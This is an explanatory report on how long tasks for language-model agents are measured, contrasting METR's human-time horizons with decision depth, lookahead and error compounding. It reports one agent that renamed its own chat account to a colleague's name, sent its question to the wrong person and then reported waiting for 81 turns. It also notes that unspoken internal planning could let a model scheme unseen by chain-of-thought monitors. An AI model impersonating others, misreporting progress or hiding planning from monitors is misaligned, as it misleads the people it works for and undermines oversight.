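# Human completion time and decision depth in long tasks for language-model agents

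## Human time and decision depth: two measures of a long task

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers usually measure the length of such a task by its human completion time, which is how long a skilled person takes to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this to define the widely used 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which a fitted curve gives an agent a 50% chance of success. Human completion time puts very different tasks on one scale, but it doesn't measure decision depth, which is how far ahead an agent has to look to choose its next step well. A chess problem that takes a person ten minutes can have much greater decision depth than clerical work that takes a week.

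A time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the measure, cautions against reading it as the length of time for which a model can work independently. A model that succeeds at a task is usually much faster than the person.

### The agent loop

The programmer Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends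 the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from reward. The policy is the rule that maps the history so far to the next action. In this case, it is the model together with its tools. A rollout is a continuation played out from a given point to see how it ends. The value of a point under a given policy is the average result of rollouts from there, so if a task can only succeed or fail, the value is the probability of success. The nominal horizon is the number of steps from the start of the task to its end.

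Logs are a poor guide even to the nominal horizon, because they include wasted actions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the fewest effective actions that an optimal policy would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight, however many clicks a particular agent wastes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. It describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. The run was long but had little decision depth, since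 checking the recipient's name would have exposed the misdirected message at once.

### Two eight-hour tasks

In one hypothetical task, an agent translates 480 small functions from an old programming language into a new one. Each function takes a minute and comes with an immediate pass-or-fail test. In a second hypothetical task, an agent builds a system for storing records, also in 480 one-minute steps. The first step is to choose between two storage layouts, and the next 478 steps go equally smoothly with either. At the end of the eighth hour, the full-sized data arrives, and the system fails if it has the wrong layout.

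Each task takes a skilled person eight hours and has a nominal horizon of 480 steps. The translator never has to look further than the next test result, and a mistake wastes a minute. A builder who judges progress by the tests passed so far will see no difference between the two layouts until the last step. The decision depth is 480 at the builder's first choice but may well be one at most of the later ones. Depth is therefore a property of each decision, and a single figure for a whole task has to be some kind of average or maximum.

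Timing more people would not reveal the difference. METR averages only the successful completion times, using the geometric mean, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Someone who picks the wrong layout and gives up after eight hours is therefore left out of the average. Half of the experts could fail because of their first choice, and METR would still record an eight-hour task.

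The work needed to make a decision also depends on how many alternatives must be tried. The storage task is deep but narrow, so two complete rollouts, or sixteen hours of work, settle which layout is right. If each of the first ten steps were a choice between two options, with no result before the end, trying every combination would take 1,024 complete rollouts, or 8,192 hours. For this reason, *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines a formal measure, the effective horizon, that combines the depth of lookahead with the number of rollouts.

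Some similar-sounding terms measure something other than decision depth. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* uses "compositional depth" for the number of nested sub-goals and conditional branches. That number rises when an agent must do one thing if a file exists and another if it does not, but an agent that can check for the file does not need to look ahead. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) use "planning horizon" for the number of steps that an agent plans before it calls any tool. They compared agents that planned one call at a time with agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a call failed. On questions that required chains of lookups in knowledge bases or Wikipedia, they found no significant difference in accuracy, and the complete plans used between a third and a half as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and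 writes). This is useful evidence about how often an agent should stop to consult feedback, but it is not very informative about decision depth, because an agent can write a forty-step plan by repeatedly adding whichever step looks best next.

### Greedy steps and their evaluators

A greedy step is an action chosen because it scores best now, without considering later steps. The definition is incomplete without an evaluator, the rule that scores the actions. The evaluator might be the number of tests passed, the model's own rating of the code, or the average result of a hundred random rollouts. Different evaluators can rank the same two actions in opposite orders.

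Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, make the dependence exact. Take an evaluator v that assigns a number to every position. To look h steps ahead, consider the possible courses of action over the next h steps, and score each by

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(h) + v(s),

where r(i) is the reward at step i and s is the position reached after h steps. (The full version takes an average where outcomes are uncertain and gives later terms less weight.) Then take the first action of the best course, and repeat the whole procedure from the new position. With h = 1 this is the ordinary greedy step. Decision depth, in these terms, is the smallest h that reliably yields a good first action with the given v.

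By the same formula, lookahead and judgement are interchangeable. Looking h steps ahead with v gives the same choice as taking a single greedy step with a better evaluator, which scores each position by the best total obtainable from it in h − 1 further steps, with v applied at the end. If an evaluator already gives the best result attainable from every position, the greedy step is always optimal, and every decision in every task has a depth of one.

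The decision depth of 480 for the storage task applies only to a builder who has just the small tests to go by. An engineer who has seen the wrong layout fail at that size will reject it immediately, for a depth of one. A colleague without that experience might spend the first half hour on a rough load test and have the answer after thirty steps. Experience and better instruments both lower decision depth, but the task's human completion time stays close to eight hours.

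Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning by language models is a greedy policy and must therefore fail over long horizons. They prove that for any fixed score that prefers one action to another in some state, there is an environment where the greedy policy gets no reward and the best policy gets an arbitrarily large one. In their experiments, a model, by default the small LLaMA 3.1 8B, answered questions by following links through a graph of facts. Some first moves were traps that had a high immediate score but led to a poor region of the graph. The model often chose these traps under greedy selection and under beam search, which keeps several of the best-scoring partial paths, but much less often when it selected moves by short rollouts. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the strategies performed equally well.

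The experiment shows clearly how a short-sighted evaluator ruins an early decision. The theorem supports the general claim less strongly than it appears to. It fixes the score and then chooses an environment where that score fails, so it doesn't show how often a well-trained model's judgement fails on real software tasks. The analysis also assumes that chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts) amounts to a greedy policy, which is doubtful.

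### Where lookahead can happen

Suppose a decision has a depth of thirty for a given agent. Something has to work out what the thirty steps would lead to, and the model's own network is only one of the things that could do this.

An agent can try an action and see what happens. In the Codex loop, the output of each command returns to the prompt, and the model can then try something else. The compiler or test suite computes the consequences, so the model only has to read them. Trial and error does little harm when the agent can undo its actions, but it is a bad way to learn the consequences of a payment, which the agent may not be able to reverse.

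Search code outside the model can do the exploring instead, so the system can look ahead even if the model is short-sighted in each call. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes Tree of Thoughts, in which one prompt makes the model generate candidate steps, another makes it evaluate them, and a conventional search algorithm decides which branch to extend. FLARE, which Wang, Wu and colleagues propose as a remedy for greedy agents, simulates many continuations, passes their results back up the tree, commits to one action and starts again.

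Lookahead can also take place in the written chain of thought. *ReAct* (2022), an early design for alternating reasoning with tool use, treats a thought as an action that leaves the environment unchanged and returns no observation. A model can therefore write out the consequences of a bad action without causing them. The survey just mentioned, like Wang, Wu and colleagues, classes chain of thought as greedy because it follows one path and forgets the alternatives, but this is true of only some reasoning text. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on game trees converted into text, one to three moves deep and two to five moves wide. The model then wrote out such trees itself before choosing a move. In one chess position, its direct evaluation favoured the wrong move, but the written search found the only winning one.

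That paper calls the method "internal search" because no outside controller runs it. The name is better kept for a comparison of possible futures within the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to each output. Such a comparison is harder to observe because no text records it. The clearest evidence that training can produce something close to this comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports causal evidence that Leela, a strong chess network, uses information about future moves when it picks the present one. The tests followed a single line of play and did not show that Leela compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line.

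The planning distances found so far in language models are short. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a strict test of planning, in which an internal representation of a later word must both cause the model to produce that word and shape the words before it. Qwen-3 14B, a mid-sized open model, passes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a feature for "accountant" leads the model to write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, even the larger models in the study seldom planned far ahead. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, has a 50% time horizon of roughly three minutes when it must answer without written reasoning. This limits how much work the activations do without written reasoning, but the limit is measured in human completion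 time, and three minutes of human work may have high or low decision depth.

An agent's behaviour alone does not show which of these places produced its choice. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives the example of a traveller who turns left at a junction and may have compared both roads, repeated a habit or followed a local rule. Looking inside the network does not easily settle the question either. Sion trained a probe on a model's activations to identify the paths the model had not chosen. The probe got 2% of paired cases right, while a baseline given only the text and the observed choice got 19.5%. Sion rightly does not conclude that the model represented no alternatives, because the probe itself may have been poor.

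Decision depth matters for AI safety because, if long tasks need deep lookahead, rewarding models for finishing them may favour networks that search internally. People who supervise a model by reading its chain of thought would not see that search, and Hanna and Ameisen warn that unspoken planning could let a model scheme without alerting its monitors. But a task can take a human many hours and still have a depth of one at every step. Even when a decision is deep, training would favour internal search only to the extent that the model cannot decide more easily through better judgement, trying actions in the environment, running search code or reasoning in writing.

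## METR's timed tasks and what fills the human hours

METR bases its time horizons on tasks that skilled people have completed while being timed. Kwa and colleagues drew the 170 tasks in their 2025 paper from three sources. The shortest 66 take a person between one and thirty seconds, and one of these only involves picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between one minute and thirty hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that are each eight hours long. A program scores the results.

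### From timed attempts to a horizon

The people METR timed were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to finish as quickly as possible. They made just over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues counted 236 successes in 249 attempts on the tasks of a few seconds, but only 286 in 558 attempts on the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

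The geometric mean of n successful times is the nth root of their product. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is the square root of sixteen, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. One very slow person therefore affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. For 21 HCAST tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the time themselves. The seven RE-Bench tasks have a fixed rating of eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The human completion time for these tasks is therefore closer to a budget than to a measurement of how long the work needed.

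Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and every run counts as a success or a failure. The researchers fit the following curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's human completion time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each agent, the fit produces β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the probability of success is σ(0), or one half.

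Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on thirty-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of sixteen as the human completion time rises by the same factor, so β is 1 (with natural logarithms) and the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). Substituting p = 0.8 and t = 30 minutes gives h = 120 minutes. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, although nobody has tested it on a two-hour task.

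With many tasks of different lengths, no curve of this shape will match every success rate exactly, so the regression finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to similar tasks. Each task is weighted by one divided by the square root of the size of its family, so nine variants of the same task together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

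### The current figures

Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks with a human completion time of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the whole suite has about four human attempts per task and expert estimates for 29% of tasks.

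The new task suite changed some models' time horizons substantially. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of these changes to the different tasks and to chance. But the long-run trend hardly changed, with horizons doubling about every 196 days since 2019 in both versions. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was shorter, at 89 days in version 1.1.

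In early 2026 the best models began to exceed what the suite could measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the updated suite adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

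Most human completion times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes. Cost is an obvious reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours, more than all the attempts in the 2025 paper combined, and could easily cost over a million dollars.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data that November without assuming that the human times were exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could really be anything from just over two hours to eleven and a half.

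When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This is probably because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, so leaving that person out makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test with the available data whether METR tended to assign stronger people to harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and even the doubling time could be wrong.

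The shape of the curve is another source of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The logistic fit is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks, where a few surprising failures flatten the whole curve and raise the estimate for the hardest tasks.

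### Equal times, unequal difficulty

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' success rates. But time is not all that makes a task hard. If it were, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on every two-hour task.

GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its runs on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run only on the remaining third. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the related criticism that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, although difficulty varies widely among tasks of the same length.

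Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of models in which tasks they could complete. So something makes certain two-hour tasks hard for language models in general. It could be decision depth, but obscure subject matter or vague instructions could have the same effect.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AI systems, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human completion time. The curve is nearly flat between two and thirty minutes. Elsewhere, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of time. An agent therefore has to improve much less to go from a three-minute to a thirty-minute horizon than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

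The flat stretch is consistent with the idea that people often spend the extra minutes on work that adds little difficulty for a model, such as looking things up and typing. It may also be an accident of which tasks are in the suite. The tasks that take a few minutes could be unusually hard for their length, which would fit the sudden drop in success that Kwa and colleagues saw between the tasks under a minute and the longer HCAST tasks.

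METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that models of that time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an agent has to operate websites and desktop programs from what appears on the screen. A model that could handle 100-minute programming tasks might therefore have failed at computer-use tasks that take a person one or two minutes. This was probably because the models were bad at reading screens and clicking the right button, not because computer use required more lookahead.

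### Inside an eight-hour task

One of the longer tasks in the 2025 paper is to speed up a backtesting tool, a Python program that replays trades on past market data. The person has to write custom CUDA kernels that make the tool thirty times faster without changing what it does. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, and a kernel is a function that runs on many of the chip's processors at once. The human completion time is eight hours.

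To speed up an existing tool with CUDA kernels, a person has to read the code, find the slow parts, look up whatever they have forgotten about CUDA, write the kernels, check the output against the original and time the result. Most of these steps seem to have little decision depth, because the person can catch a bug at the next output check and a slow kernel at the next timing run.

Choosing how to divide the calculation between processors could be a much deeper decision. With a poor division, the program might pass every correctness check and become ten times faster, then stop improving well short of the target, and the person would have to rewrite most of the kernels. As with the storage layout, an experienced person would probably reject the poor division at the start. The eight hours could contain one deep decision, several or none, depending on who is working and how the original program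 is built.

A 56-minute task in the same suite seems shallow throughout. The person gets pairs of example files in two formats, has to infer the rules for converting one into the other, and writes a script that applies them. Finding the rules may take ingenuity, but anyone who guesses wrong can run the script on the examples and see the mismatch within seconds, so there is little to gain from thinking many steps ahead. The task may therefore be difficult without having much decision depth, just as a task can be long without having much.

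### METR's rule about splitting

METR does not count all lengthy work as a long task. It treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could split the problems and finish in an hour. It treats searching a ten-million-word text for a few hidden facts the same way. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

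Under this rule, the 480 independent translations described earlier would be a one-minute task done 480 times. They would count as one eight-hour task if each function had to follow names and conventions that emerged while translating the previous ones, because the work would no longer split neatly between 480 people. The translator could still choose every step by looking at the next test result.

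The rule therefore ensures that later steps in a long task depend on earlier ones, but it doesn't ensure decision depth, which concerns how far ahead one must plan. Someone debugging a system may need to remember forty failed repairs and may still choose the next one greedily, by trying whichever explanation looks most likely. An agent with a poor memory would do badly at this, and its failure would be easy to mistake for a failure to plan.

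### The cost of arriving without context

The best evidence about what fills the human hours comes from a small experiment on METR's own software. Kwa and colleagues took a few of METR's internal pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) and compared how long the work took the code's maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

If a maintainer fixes a problem in twenty minutes, a contractor at those ratios needs between 100 minutes and six hours, so 80% to 94% of the contractor's time is time the maintainer did not need. Both are fixing the same problem in the same code, so the gap must come largely from what the maintainer already knew: where the relevant code is, how to run it, and which parts tend to break.

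This suggests that much of human completion time is spent gaining context, but the ratio does not show how the contractors gained it. They may have read one file after another until they found the right place, which takes little lookahead. They may also have spent hours on repairs that a maintainer would have known would fail. In that case, some decisions were deep for the contractors but shallow for the maintainers because they knew the code. The sample was also small, and the two groups may have differed in skill as well as familiarity.

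The agents' results fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This is to be expected, since the agents, like the contractors, were seeing the code for the first time. METR's suite is built around people new to the work. METR recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, and notes that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in their normal job.

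Studies of programmers at work also find that they spend most of their time understanding code. Minelli, Mocci and Lanza (2015), in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, recorded about 200 hours of work by 18 developers inside their programming software and estimated that comprehension took roughly 70% of the time. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, followed 78 professionals on seven projects for 3,148 working hours and also recorded their activity in web browsers and document editors, where developers do much of their reading. Comprehension took about 58% of the time, navigation 24% and editing 5%. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones, which fits the gap between METR's maintainers and contractors.

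Surveys of the whole working day are less relevant to METR's self-contained tasks, which leave little room for meetings or email. Meyer, Barr and colleagues (2019), in *Today Was a Good Day*, gathered 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft, whose days included both.

Even the recordings cannot distinguish reading from looking ahead, because they capture only what a developer does with the keyboard, mouse and windows on the screen. A developer who stares at a file for ten minutes to work out what it does leaves the same trace as one who spends that time comparing two ways to redesign it, so any lookahead will mostly be counted as comprehension. Still, editing has a share of only 5%, which means that little of an eight-hour programming task is spent writing code.

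### Fewer actions than people

Agents do not have to do all of this. According to METR, they are faster largely because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a piece of code in one go, where a person would build it up through repeated small changes, and it needs to look up less. During a two-hour task, a person may make twenty visits to a documentation page that the model has more or less memorised.

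The number of decisions in a human attempt is therefore a poor estimate of an agent's nominal horizon. It may also be a poor guide to decision depth, because depth depends on what counts as a step. Suppose a person writes a 300-line program in thirty small edits, and the first edit sets a data format that matters only at the thirtieth. For the person, the first edit has a depth of thirty. An agent that writes the whole file in one action and then runs it finds out after one or two steps whether the format works.

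The model still has to handle the dependency between the format and the last lines while it writes the file, or rewrite the file after a failure. If the model gets it right the first time, the agent's log shows one successful action. It doesn't show whether the model anticipated the problem, reasoned about it in its chain of thought or reproduced a familiar pattern. Any comparison of decision depth between people and agents would first need a common step size.

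### How early agents failed

If long tasks mainly tested lookahead, failed runs should often show bad planning. Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failures by two models now long out of date, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, and sorted them by type.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
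| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Poor planning or tool choice accounted for 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's. GPT-4 failed most often by repeating actions that had already failed, which an agent can avoid by keeping track of what it has tried, without planning ahead. Such repetition caused almost none of o1's failures, half of which came from abandoning the task too early.

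These counts only weakly support the view that lookahead was a minor problem. The planning category includes choosing the wrong tool, which may be a simple gap in knowledge. A bad early decision could also be counted in another category, for example if an agent chose an unworkable design, got stuck three hours' worth of human work later and gave up. The two columns cover different tasks, because o1 succeeded at more of them and its failures came from harder ones. The small rise in planning failures could therefore reflect the tasks as much as the model.

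Sorting whole runs by their most visible fault is too coarse to measure decision depth. Measuring it properly would require going through the attempts one decision at a time, listing the realistic alternatives, and recording how many steps passed before the person or agent could detect a difference in their consequences. Nobody appears to have published such an annotation for METR's tasks.

Without one, the fall in success rates on longer tasks has at least two explanations. Longer tasks may be more likely to contain a deep decision, like the choice of storage layout, where a mistake ruins everything after it. They may also just contain more steps, each with a small chance of an error that the agent fails to repair. Either could produce the curve in the worked example, where success falls from 80% at thirty minutes to 20% at eight hours.

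## Long chains of easy steps

An agent can fail a long task without ever facing a hard decision. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99 this is about 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it is about 693.

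If the 480 independent function translations described earlier had no tests, mistakes would go unnoticed. Looking ahead would still not help, because no function affects another. Yet an agent that translates 99% of functions correctly would get all 480 right less than 1% of the time, while one that translates 99.9% correctly would do so about 62% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) concludes from this arithmetic that time horizons can keep growing exponentially even as the gains in per-step accuracy shrink. At high accuracy, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets the agent go ten times as far, although the improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps.

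Fixing mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective accuracy of 99.9%, and can also complete 693 steps.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results, with minutes of human work in place of steps. In this model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a person would need for the task, provided it has not failed already. Statisticians call this chance of failure the hazard rate. When it is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

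S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Here S(t) is the probability of success on a task with a human completion time of t, and T50 is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts the 80% time horizon, T80. Setting S(T80) to 0.8 gives T80/T50 = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, T50. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon should be about 69 times shorter than T50.

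Ord reasoned that a long task is a series of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord presented the fit as suggestive and did not claim it would hold outside METR's suite.

The observed gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than the predicted ratio of 3.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models, and chance errors should have put some of the ratios below 3.1. The people METR timed departed from the prediction even more clearly. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies a success rate of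 about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing another researcher's analysis. That analysis used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Under this curve the 50% horizon is 3.1^(1/k) times as long as the 80% horizon, so METR's ratios of four to six correspond to k values of about 0.8 to 0.6.

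### Explaining the wider gap

Tasks of unequal difficulty can produce a falling hazard rate even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. If an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks in a suite and eight hours on the other half, its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 90 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The hazard rate is constant within every task, but the overall curve flattens because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

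Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any logistic curve of METR's kind whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or equally well from tasks in which the hazard rate rises. So however precisely METR measures success rates at different task lengths, those rates can't show that agents become more reliable during a task.

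The GPT-5 results described earlier are direct evidence that difficulty varies a great deal. On about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5's runs either all succeeded or all failed. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, six runs (the number METR now launches per task) would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of them. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across METR's data, where an agent's runs on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Unequal difficulty is therefore the best-supported explanation for at least part of the gap.

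Repeated runs can also help test whether the hazard rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult two-hour task succeeds. If the two short runs both succeed more often than the long run does, risk must be growing faster than task length. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate. The rate appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest models in version 1.1 of the suite, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that the first half hour of a long task is as hard as a complete half-hour task, which may be false.

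Error recovery doesn't explain the gap by itself. If an agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes throughout every task, its hazard rate is ten times lower and both horizons are ten times longer, so their ratio remains 3.1. To widen the gap, recovery would have to improve as a run continues or work better on some tasks than on others. The second is plausible, because Kwa and colleagues observed that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback, where mistakes are harder to notice. This variation would be one reason tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

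The gap could also arise because some steps matter far more than others. Later evidence from restarted coding runs tests this directly. Suppose every task begins with a choice that the agent gets fatally wrong 10% of the time, after which the hazard rate is constant. That choice accounts for half of the failures allowed at the 80% success threshold, but only a fifth of those allowed at the 50% threshold. The ratio of the 50% time horizon to the 80% time horizon is then almost exactly five, in the middle of METR's range. The ratio alone therefore can't distinguish a suite of mixed difficulty from one in which every task has a risky opening.

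### Why a good fit would not show that steps are greedy

Even a ratio of exactly 3.1 would not have shown that an agent can choose each step greedily. Suppose an agent never makes small mistakes but meets a deep decision at random, on average once every four hours of human work, and gets half of these decisions wrong. Its success rate falls exponentially with a half-life of about five and a half hours. An agent that makes only shallow mistakes, with a tiny chance of a fatal one each minute, can have exactly the same curve. The hazard rate, which measures how often agents fail, therefore doesn't show how far ahead they would have had to look to succeed.

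*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* argues that a model without any steps fits the data about as well as a chain of subtasks. The post treats an attempt at a task like a game between two rated players, the agent and the task. In a Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability a/(a + b). If the agent's strength is its 50% horizon h and the task's strength is its human completion time t, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t). This is the logistic curve from the earlier worked example, and its 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon. In this model, human time is only a rating of the task's overall difficulty.

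### Carrying out a plan

To measure the effect of length alone, researchers need tasks known to require no lookahead. Sinha and colleagues built one from simple addition. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words it received set out the plan, so it had nothing to decide, and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge it needed.

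The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed at about 50% or higher until turn 69. A 50% chance over 15 turns implies an average accuracy of only about 95.5% per turn, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

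Larger models kept working correctly for many more turns than smaller ones, although they were hardly better on the first turn. Model size therefore made a big difference even though the task required no planning and the models had all the knowledge they needed. If the same results had come from a complicated software project, readers might have credited the larger models with better planning.

Sinha and colleagues separated two causes of the decline in accuracy by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a long history reduced accuracy even without errors. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and inserting more of them lowered it more. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and they think it happens because training to predict likely text teaches a model to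 continue patterns in the preceding text, including patterns of mistakes.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them worse. Asking models to check their own answers did not completely solve this problem, but removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it.

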